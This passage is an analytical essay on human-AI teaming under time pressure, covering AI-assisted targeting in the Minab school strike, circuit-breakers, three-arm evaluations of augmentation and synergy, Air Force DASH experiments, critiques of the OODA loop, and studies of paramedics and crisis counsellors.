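Three people told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, although the target-development platform contained alerts about it (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). If their account is right, adding another warning would do little. A stronger design would keep a target off the approved list until someone had reviewed a recent image, and would require a second person to authorise any exception.

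Former officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that people had overlooked clear signs that the building was a school, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). But a Pentagon investigation found that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike along with outdated intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Human error does not rule out a contribution from the tool. Software that works as intended can still pass on a false record, and a recommendation can make that record look recently checked.

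The full findings could settle more of this, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official told reporters that the command then needed to examine failures going back years, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

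### What one target every 86 seconds means

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. This is the rate at which US forces struck targets, and it does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. The time available depends on how many teams worked at once:

time per target = number of teams × 86 seconds

One team working without a break would have 86 seconds for each target, 10 teams would have about 14 minutes, and 100 teams almost two and a half hours. Planners may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours to minutes, but checking each building on a list is a separate task.

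Records from the software would be better evidence. They could show when a reviewer opened each target's file, which images and reports the reviewer looked at, how old these were, and when the approval came. The shortest reviews matter more than the average, since a school approved as a target in 20 seconds would barely change the average if hundreds of other targets took an hour each. The share of recommendations that reviewers rejected would also help. If they approved everything, either the recommendations were unusually good or the approvals were a formality. Inserting targets with known errors during exercises would help to show which was true.

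Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Neither account gives review times for Minab. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, put more weight on checking results afterwards. He told O'Connor that past civilian casualties often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same error faster.

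### Fixing thresholds and stopping rules in advance

People who have no time to judge each action can judge the rules beforehand. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) argues that AI is reducing Boyd's loop to two steps: software predicts, then acts as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. White wants commanders to set these thresholds before a fight, test the software under stress, and install circuit-breakers that automatically halt it when something goes wrong. ACAS X shows that this approach can work, since its designers weighed collisions against false alarms long before any pilot had only seconds to respond.

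A circuit-breaker stops software after a set number of actions until a person has checked them, which limits errors that a confidence threshold would miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that software is normally wrong on 2 percent of its actions, but a faulty data feed raises this to 40 percent without lowering its confidence. If it acts 100 times before anyone notices, about 40 of those actions will be wrong. If it must stop for a check after every 10 actions, about 4 will be wrong before the first check. The circuit-breaker also slows the software when nothing is wrong, so it suits work in which a pause does little harm.

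A confidence threshold would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. If the record was false, software could still have given the site a high confidence score as a military facility. A limit on the age of images could have caught the problem, but only if hurried staff, who reportedly bypassed the existing warnings, could not bypass it too. The rules therefore have to specify who may suspend them, and that should not be the person under the most pressure to finish the list.

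White also identifies risks in letting software act on its predictions. An opponent can deceive the software, rare events may be missing from its data, and two opposing systems can drive a crisis out of control by reacting to each other. Rules set in advance reduce only the risks that people foresaw when writing them. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were such rules, and they proved too broad.

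Stopping an automated system can also be dangerous. A Patriot battery that shuts down after a suspicious launch leaves the people it protects exposed to the next real missile. A stopping rule needs to specify what happens next, such as switching from automatic fire to firing only with an operator's consent.

*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes that commanders set the intent, limits and engagement criteria while machines observe, analyse and execute. It argues that a person must still make the decision itself, because handing it to a machine would sacrifice accountability for the use of force. This is persuasive when the person has time to decide. But if a missile will arrive in 10 seconds and an operator needs 13 to understand the warning, asking for consent makes the operator answerable for a decision they could not really make.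 The people who set the criteria and chose automatic mode are then better placed to answer for the result.

Buildings don't move, so commanders can usually delay an attack on one long enough to look at a new image. The case for letting a machine act alone is therefore much stronger for missile defence than for a target list like the one that included the school.

Even good rules may weaken the people who have to take over when the rules fail. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop quick judgement through practice, and that relying on AI erodes it. They also warn that commanders who all use the same models may lose the variety of views that would reveal a shared mistake. Their argument is theoretical, but Parasuraman and colleagues raise a similar concern about losing skills in their procedure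 for choosing levels of automation. If a circuit-breaker is to hand control back in the middle of an attack to a crew that has spent months watching automatic mode, the crew will need regular practice at deciding for itself, including on false alarms.

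## Testing the person and the tool together

Software can do well on recorded calls without helping the dispatcher who uses it. To find out whether a tool helps, an evaluator needs to compare three test conditions: the person alone, the tool alone, and the person with the tool. The result is called augmentation if the person with the tool does better than the person alone, and synergy if they also do better than the tool alone.

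Suppose a dispatcher working alone judges 75 of 100 calls correctly, and the software alone judges 85 correctly. When they work together, the dispatcher corrects 6 of the software's errors but wrongly overrides 4 of its good answers. The result is 85 + 6 − 4, or 87 correct calls, which is synergy. A hurried dispatcher who corrects only 2 errors and still overrides 4 good answers gets 83. (These figures are invented.)

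An evaluator who left out the tool-alone arm would see the hurried dispatcher improve from 75 to 83 and might approve the design. With all three arms, the evaluator would also see that the software scores 85 when nobody overrides it. This shows that the dispatcher needs more time to check, or better evidence to check with. It doesn't mean the dispatch centre should remove the dispatcher, who may catch the rare errors that do the most harm.

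The tool-alone arm usually takes little work, because an evaluator can run the software on the same cases and score its answers. But recorded calls contain only the answers to questions that one dispatcher asked. If an alert would have led the dispatcher to ask about the gasping, evaluators need an actor who can answer as the caller.

### Deadlines and wrong advice

Each arm needs the same realistic deadline, and the evaluator has to measure both time and accuracy. Suppose the dispatcher who gets 87 calls right takes so long that 10 of those judgements come too late. That leaves 77 useful judgements, fewer than the hurried dispatcher's 83 if all of those are on time. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would choose the slower design. The test should also include the radio traffic and other calls that compete for a dispatcher's attention.

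The test also needs enough cases in which the tool is wrong. Software that is wrong on 5 percent of calls makes only about five errors in 100, too few to show how often dispatchers catch them. An evaluator can add more errors, but this changes the overall scores. Suppose that dispatchers using the tool are right on 95 percent of calls when it is right and on 40 percent when it is wrong:

| | Test in which the tool is wrong on 20% of calls | Everyday work in which it is wrong on 5% |
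|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 80% correct | 95% correct |
| Dispatcher with the tool | 84% correct | 92% correct |

In the test, the dispatcher and the software together seem to do better than either alone, but in everyday work the dispatcher would make the software's results worse. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, then weight the two figures by how often the tool is wrong in practice. Even the weighted result may be too optimistic, because people who see an error on every fifth call have more reason to stay alert than people who see one on every twentieth.

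### What hundreds of experiments found

The largest summary of such experiments is an automated meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) in *AutoAnalysis*. It pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On average, people did better with the AI than alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

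The researchers measured these differences with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary:

g = (average score with the tool − average score for comparison) / standard deviation × a small-sample correction

Augmentation is the gain over the person alone, and g was 0.53. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, people with the AI would average about 75. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the AI would do better than about 70 percent of people without it. Synergy is the gain over the person alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in each experiment, and g was −0.35. With the same standard deviation, the person and the AI together would score 3.5 points below the better of the two.

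The same researchers found a similar pattern in an earlier meta-analysis of almost entirely different studies, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024).

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
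| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The intervals for synergy overlap, so the drop from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that people and AI now work together less well. The newer estimate also uses far fewer experiments. In 2024, the researchers accepted only papers with all three arms, but in 2026 they also accepted papers that had not tested the AI alone. Most had not, which left 54 experiments for the synergy estimate. When the researchers removed eight outliers, the estimate changed from −0.35 to −0.20.

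The augmentation estimate may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, selection and data extraction. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. In similar samples, a second AI from another company agreed with 90 percent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 percent of those based on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the extracted data.

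Results varied greatly between experiments, which is a more serious limit for designers because the average can't predict how a particular tool will perform. Much depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 data, synergy averaged 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

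### Dividing the work and explaining the advice

In the 2026 data, augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. On an emergency call, the software might detect gasps while the dispatcher asks questions, instead of both judging the whole call. In the 2024 data, only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the true value could have been anywhere from a clear loss to a large gain.

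Augmentation was also greater in 2026 when the AI explained its output, but explanations made no significant difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both newer findings as ideas to test. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they examined each feature separately, so experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using better AI or easier tasks.

One such difference may be whether people found out the right answer afterwards. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers from 2024. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy averaged −0.31. When they had both, it averaged 0.30, though that estimate comes from 24 effect sizes and the true value could plausibly be slightly negative. Feedback may let people learn which explanations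 accompany good advice. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so this remains a hypothesis.

### The missing evidence on time pressure

Neither meta-analysis reports how many experiments put people under time pressure. In 2024, the researchers recorded 11 features of each experiment, including the type of task, the type of AI and who took part, but not whether there was a deadline. In the 2026 paper, Berger and colleagues added details such as practice, incentives and the order of advice, but they didn't analyse time pressure either. They found that all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online experiments in which people did one task at a time, so none reproduced the conditions of a dispatcher who is also answering the radio.

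The pooled averages also mix speed with accuracy. For measures such as completion time, where lower is better, the researchers reversed the sign so that a positive g always meant better performance. An experiment in which AI made people faster but less accurate could therefore contribute one positive and one negative effect that nearly cancel. A designer whose users have 60 seconds to decide needs to see the two results separately. The 2024 paper urged researchers to report completion time and the practical consequences of different errors.

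The evidence on time pressure therefore comes from individual experiments, such as the experiment with invented patients, in which time pressure made people follow bad advice more often. This is too little evidence to estimate how much a deadline changes augmentation or synergy in general.

### A condition for synergy

A test is more useful if it shows why the person and the tool succeeded or failed together. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) sort every case into one of eight patterns of reliance, based on whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. The last two columns of the table show one set of invented counts that produces the 87 and 83 correct calls in the dispatcher example.

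| Person at first | AI | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 65 | 65 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 16 | 16 |
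| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 5 | 5 |

(These names count any switch to the AI's answer as over-reliance, even when the AI is right.)

If the final decision never departs from an answer that the person and the AI agree on, there is synergy exactly when both of these hold:

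AI errors that the person overrules > good AI answers that the person rejects

the person's errors that the AI corrects > the person's good judgements that the AI overturns

The first inequality means the pair does better than the AI alone, and the second means it does better than the person alone. Both hold for the unhurried dispatcher (6 > 4 and 16 > 4). Only the second holds for the hurried dispatcher (16 > 8), because 2 corrections do not make up for 4 rejected answers. When the AI is more accurate than the person, an evaluator needs to check only the first inequality, because the second follows from it.

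People sometimes change an answer that they and the AI agreed on. When they do, the left side of each inequality minus the right side must be greater than the number of shared right answers the person abandoned minus the number of shared wrong answers the person corrected.

The condition is exact, but it can only account for results after a test, not predict whether a new display will meet it. To use it, an evaluator has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. This is easy when the person gives a first answer before the advice appears. When the advice appears first, the evaluator can estimate the patterns only by having similar people judge the same cases unaided.

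### Seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. Synergy appeared in only three of them: the spinal X-rays, the ulcerative colitis videos and the colorectal videos.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors overruled | Good AI answers rejected |
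|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bowel bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians improved with the AI in all seven sets, so all seven would have looked like successes if the AI had not also been tested alone. In the four sets without synergy, the AI had been more accurate than the unaided clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage suppresses the human corrections needed for synergy. They recommend cognitive forcing, such as requiring clinicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

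Their counts, though, suggest that the clinicians' main problem in those four sets was rejecting good advice rather than giving in to bad advice. Clinicians whose first diagnosis was right kept it against a wrong AI in 85 to 91 percent of cases, more often than in two of the three sets with synergy. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, they still kept their own in 59 to 84 percent of cases. They had already recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

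The condition is also harder to meet when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, because when only one of them is right, it is more often the AI. Clinicians who could not tell which was right, and kept their own view equally often in either case, would reject more correct answers than they fixed errors, even if they were as vigilant as before. To show that a stronger AI makes clinicians less likely to correct its errors, researchers would have to give comparable clinicians the same cases with AIs of different accuracy.

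The gain of nine percentage points on spinal X-rays is the most impressive result, but it comes from only 12 images. Clinicians were unusually good at keeping right answers and dropping wrong ones on those images. The useful figure for a designer is how well people tell good advice from bad, which can also be measured for dispatchers.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), on AI for directing combat under time pressure. In sprints of about two weeks in Las Vegas, companies and a military software team built prototype tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

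| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software's output | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable against a target or other object | Measured as a baseline | Errors "on par" with people's | Decisions seven times faster on average |
| DASH 2, July | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes for three options | About 8 seconds for ten options; accuracy similar to people's | Tested, but no separate accuracy published |
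| DASH 3, September | Plan complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | No score published |

DASH 1 came closest to a three-arm test. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that battle managers worked through one scenario with only their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the people had. Because everyone worked without the new software first, some of the improvement could have come from practice. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software.

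In DASH 2, crews with and without software competed at choosing weapons. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, only 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though developers thought one adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. The 16-minute and 8-second figures come from Major General Robert Claude, who took part and spoke to the defence news site The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He warned that not all the options were viable, since software might, for example, suggest an infrared-guided weapon without considering that clouds would block its sensor.

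Extra options also take time to check. If an officer needed 2 minutes for each one, all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people needed to create three themselves. The software would save time only if it ranked the options well enough for the officer to check just a few.

In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, reported that in DASH 3 the best tool's plans were 97 percent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for people. The tasks included long-range strikes and moving aircraft to another base. The account does not explain who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. It also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and picking that tool after seeing the results exaggerates the difference.

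Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress by giving them unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered them. The company with the best tool had spent time converting the documents and spreadsheets into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

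DASH 3 therefore supports the claim that good software can draft plans much faster than people working on unfamiliar problems, and that more of its drafts may be usable. It does not show how well an officer and the software plan together. One lieutenant who took part described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team something to build on. To measure synergy, the Air Force would need to include the revision time and score the plans after officers had revised them, since officers might fix the few bad plans or spoil some good ones.

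Published accounts of later experiments do not fill this gap. In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports a captain's claim that his team could complete five or six assignments in the time one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had a week of practice. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another sprint, in which researchers compared runs with and without the companies' tools and showed crews the results as they worked, but it gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

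### Why one session is not enough

Nearly all the evidence on how well people work with AI comes from their first encounter with a tool. Berger and colleagues found that 332 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from studies with a single session, and that people typically judged about 30 cases. A dispatcher may use the same software for years and grow complacent, develop alert fatigue, or learn its typical mistakes and use it better.

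Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 had dealt with repeated use. They propose measuring several effects, which are easiest to see with invented figures for dispatchers tested on the same 100 calls after six months:

| Experience with the tool | Tool available in the test? | Correct calls |
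|---|---|---|
| None | No | 75 |
| None | Yes, for the first time | 83 |
| Six months | Yes | 79 |
| Six months | No | 70 |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, 83 − 75, or 8 calls. The habituation effect is the change from repeated use, 79 − 83, or −4. Their sum is the overall effect after six months, a gain of 4 calls, which is half what a one-session test would have found. The skilling effect is the change in unaided performance, 70 − 75, or −5, which means people have lost skill. It would be positive if they had learned from the tool.

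With these figures, the tool would still improve dispatchers' average performance unless it was unavailable on more than 44 percent of calls. This average can be misleading because the tool may fail during a storm or a cyberattack, just when many people need help. A centre that sees this kind of skill loss could have dispatchers take some practice calls without the tool.

The software's benefit can shrink because dispatchers become complacent or because they begin to ignore it. Complacent dispatchers need practice at catching errors, while those who ignore the software may need fewer false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users to find out which has happened. An evaluator could also count, month by month, how often dispatchers abandon a correct first judgement for wrong advice and how often they reject good advice. A rise in the first would suggest complacency, and a rise in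 the second would suggest that they were ignoring the software.

To measure all the effects in one trial, Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning people to several schedules. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. Comparing new users with long-term users shows habituation, and comparing people who have just lost the tool with those who never had it shows any change in skill. This takes more people than a simple comparison, so a small dispatch centre might measure only the overall effect. It could test unaided skill with simulated calls, which would avoid withdrawing a useful tool during real ones.

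Turning the tool on and off at random for each case, as in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, does not solve the problem. A dispatcher who has seen alerts on earlier calls may listen differently on the next one, even when the alert is hidden. The calls without alerts then no longer show how the dispatcher would have worked without ever using the software.

Researchers do not yet know how common skill loss is. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence as nascent and note that there is no settled way to measure the loss. Their method assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, but companies often update AI models. An update can remove errors that people had learned to catch and introduce new ones, so a centre should repeat at least a short three-arm test before switching to the new version.

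Longer tests will not necessarily give worse results. In three datasets that recorded decisions in order, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were if they received informative signals about its performance. A trial that reveals the right answer after every case may therefore overestimate how quickly dispatchers will learn, because they rarely get such prompt feedback. Evaluators should give people only the feedback they will get at work.

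## Where military decision-cycle models stop fitting civilian work

John Boyd first developed his ideas about the decision cycle for fighter pilots, who need to react faster than their opponents. A pilot who can react in 4 seconds has an advantage over an opponent who needs 6, but loses it if the opponent gets down to 3. A house fire or cardiac arrest also limits the time for a decision, but neither is an opponent who can respond by deciding faster. The fire crew and the dispatcher who gets chest compressions started need to act in time, regardless of how fast anyone else decides.

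*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) quotes the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". An enemy that reacts gives military staffs a reason to hurry that most civilian workers don't have.

### Why both sides may stop checking

Suppose two opposing military staffs use AI tools, and each has to decide whether to check its tool's output before acting. Checking catches mistakes but takes time, and the side that acts first gains an advantage. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's result and the second is B's. (These figures are invented.)

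| | B checks | B skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips the check | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B checks, A gets 4 points by skipping and 3 by checking. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by checking. A therefore scores higher by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

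The game fits when acting first brings a real advantage and mistakes do fairly little harm to the side that makes them. If skipping the check lost a side more than 1 extra point on average through mistakes, checking would be the better choice whatever the opponent did. An air-defence crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft may easily lose more than it gained by being quick.

The result can also change if the two sides expect to meet again. Suppose each side checks until it sees the other skip, and skips from then on. If there is an even chance of another encounter after each one, a side can expect two encounters in total. It can then expect 6 points whether it always checks or skips at once (4 now and 2 later). If another encounter is more likely than that, always checking scores higher. But this works only if each side can see what the other does, and an opponent can't easily tell whether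 an officer read the screen before pressing a key.

Some mistakes harm both sides. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, cites a 2020 wargame by RAND, a US research organisation, in which decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation and the machines struggled to respond to signals of de-escalation. If two unchecked systems could start a war that neither side wanted, both skipping the check might leave each side with 0 instead of 2. Each side would then do better to check if it expected the other to skip, but it would still gain by skipping if it expected the other to check.

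The dispatcher on the kitchen call may also have good reason to skip a check, but only because delay harms the patient. Some civilian workers do face opponents. A computer intruder blocked by a security team will look for another way in, and share traders compete to act first. Designers can tell whether their users face an opponent by asking whether anyone gains when the user is slow.

### Objections from military researchers

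Some military researchers doubt that the OODA loop describes even military decisions well. Johnson lists their complaints, including that the loop is too simple, is of little use in civil wars or nuclear crises, and is hard to test.

In *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model*, Bryant (2004), who worked for Canada's defence research agency, objects that the loop has no explicit place for goals or plans. This makes a commander look like someone who waits for events and responds to them. Bryant also argues that people need some idea of what matters before they know where to look. In his view, the loop hides this and so may encourage the belief that collecting more data will solve the problem.

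His alternative, the CECA loop (critique, explore, compare, adapt), starts with a plan. People hold one mental model of how they want things to go and another of how things currently are. They question the plan to find the assumptions it depends on, then look for evidence that those assumptions are wrong, filtering out most other information. They then compare the two models. If the models differ, people ignore the difference, change the method or change the goal. They continue to act on the plan while they monitor it, so action is not a separate step.

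On the kitchen call, the plan might be for the caller to do compressions until the ambulance arrives. The plan assumes her husband is on a firm surface, she has the strength to continue, and his heart has stopped. The dispatcher can ask about all three while she keeps pressing. If she tires, the dispatcher can change the method by asking her to fetch a neighbour, but if her husband wakes up, the goal changes.

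Bryant acknowledges that people who look only for information relevant to their plan may miss something unexpected. He presented CECA again in *Rethinking OODA* (2009). The 2004 paper draws on research in cognitive psychology, but it includes no experiment comparing people who follow CECA with people who follow OODA.

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer objected to calling Boyd's model a loop. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, he pointed out that its many feedback connections make it a set of stages with several loops. His own version, the dynamic OODA loop, adds the mission and the delays before an action takes effect.

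Daniels is more concerned with how people use the loop to promote military AI. He argues that a quick decision can be a bad one, and that a side may do better to wait until acting gives it the greatest advantage. The focus on speed can also lead planners to assume that an opponent thinks as they do. And a model of one pilot may not scale up to an organisation whose many members work at different paces. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that the value of a decision depends on whether the organisation's understanding has kept up with events, as well as on speed.

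Johnson objects to automating the loop mainly because software lacks the understanding of context that Boyd called orientation. Software learns from past cases, but wars differ, and there is hardly any data on nuclear war. Johnson also doubts that armies can contain the risk by using AI only for small tactical decisions, since these can have strategic consequences. His argument is theoretical and dates from 2022, and AI has since become much better at unfamiliar problems. This progress weakens his claims about what software can't do, but not his point about tactical decisions.

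One example close to civilian medicine is an AI assistant that NATO's transformation command and a team at Johns Hopkins University were developing to help decide which casualties to treat first when there are too many to treat at once. Critics asked whether injured civilians would have to wait behind soldiers and who would be responsible if someone died because of the ranking, neither of which can be settled by producing the ranking faster.

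### What Boyd's defenders reply

Defenders of Boyd reply that these critics mostly attack the simplified diagram. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, writes that for Boyd the advantage lay "not in speed alone" but in shaping and disrupting the adversary's orientation. Johnson also defends Boyd on this point, treating the loop, which Boyd never meant as a rigorously tested model, as an analogy for how commanders adapt to new circumstances.

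Raska uses the emphasis on orientation to criticise military AI. He warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret each event until nobody is sure what is happening. On this view, a commander who automates orientation to speed up the loop weakens its most important part.

The defence is fair to Boyd, but it makes the loop less useful to civilian designers. They can't use an analogy to predict whether dispatchers will do better with one display or another. The idea of disrupting an adversary's orientation also doesn't apply to work without an adversary. Boyd's account of how experience shapes perception and how people correct themselves still applies, but other models cover much of it too.

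Even the advice on acting quickly may depend on having an opponent. *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012), a sympathetic reading, recommends that people facing a thinking opponent use implicit guidance as much as possible, acting directly on their orientation without deliberating. Ambulance crews describe a different way of coping with pressure.

### Ambulance crews

For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical technicians and paramedics in the United States about their work and how AI might help. Several said that under stress they fall back on their training. One said that people who go by instinct can start to make mistakes, so crews follow the protocol. Hou and colleagues interpret this as the same process as the fire commanders' rapid recognition. But the interviewee was contrasting instinct with protocol, so the remark supports a well-practised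 checklist at least as strongly as it supports intuition.

The researchers divided an emergency response into ten stages. They grouped the clinicians' ideas for AI into 11 uses and assigned these to stages, based partly on the interviews and partly on their own expertise.

| Stage of the response | Suggested uses, out of 11 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch call | 3 | Transcribing speech |
| Drive to the scene | 3 | Recording when things happened |
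| Arrival at the scene | 2 | Transcribing speech and recording events |
| First contact with the patient | 3 | Keeping track of the protocol |
| Assessment | 10 | Interpreting heart tracings |
| Treatment | 10 | Calculating doses |
| Departure from the scene | 4 | Double-checking the crew's work |
| Drive to the hospital | 10 | Answering medical questions |
| At the hospital | 5 | Drafting the report |
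| After the response | 2 | Drafting the report |

Most of the clinicians' suggestions for AI help were for the stages in which they assess and treat the patient. Yet Hou and colleagues suggest that on the most serious calls, AI might collect data silently, without giving crews prompts to evaluate. That could spare an overloaded crew a distraction, but it would also withhold help during those stages. Only a test could show which effect matters more.

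The researchers asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was always right, and did not evaluate a working tool. Of the 25 clinicians, 19 raised concerns about inaccurate or invented information from AI, 15 about extra mental load or disruption, and 9 about liability. One expected to be held liable if they followed an AI's choice of protocol and it turned out to be wrong.

A pilot alone in a cockpit can complete the whole decision loop, but on an emergency call the information passes through many people. Clinicians compared this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes each time someone repeats it. One said that New York's fire department dispatchers use the category "injury major" for anything from a hurt toe to an amputation. The clinician had also gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Software that helped dispatchers pick a category faster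 would only get the same vague label to the crew sooner.

Decisions can also stall because people disagree. In one case, a clinician at a remote scene wanted to call a helicopter, but a paramedic who had not yet arrived said no. The two could communicate only through someone else. Faster software for either of them would not have settled who had the authority to decide. A shared display of the patient's condition might have helped, and so might a rule that the person at the scene decides.

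Sometimes the right decision is to wait. Crews may stay back from an unsafe scene until the police have secured it, even though the patient may be getting worse. If managers judged a tool by how much it shortened the time from arrival to first contact, they would reward crews for going in before the scene was safe. A better tool would offer "wait" as an action, with a condition for ending it, such as police confirmation that the scene is secure.

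A crew usually also needs consent from a patient who is awake and able to decide, so the time budget has to include asking for it. A designer can shorten that conversation with clearer wording or a translation tool, but can't remove it, because the patient might say no. The husband in the kitchen can't be asked, so the dispatcher has to act without his consent.

### Crisis counsellors

In crisis counselling, a faster reply may be worse even if its content is correct. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied a free WhatsApp hotline in India where counsellors could ask a language model to draft their next message, then edit, send or discard the draft. In a survey, 56 counsellors who had used this "copilot" for at least a month rated it highly.

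| Counsellors' opinion of the copilot | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is helpful | 98% |
| It helps them structure and phrase sentences | 84% |
| It makes them more efficient | 80% |
| It reduces their stress | 79% |
| It improves their counselling skills | 70% |
| It helps to keep clients safe | 68% |

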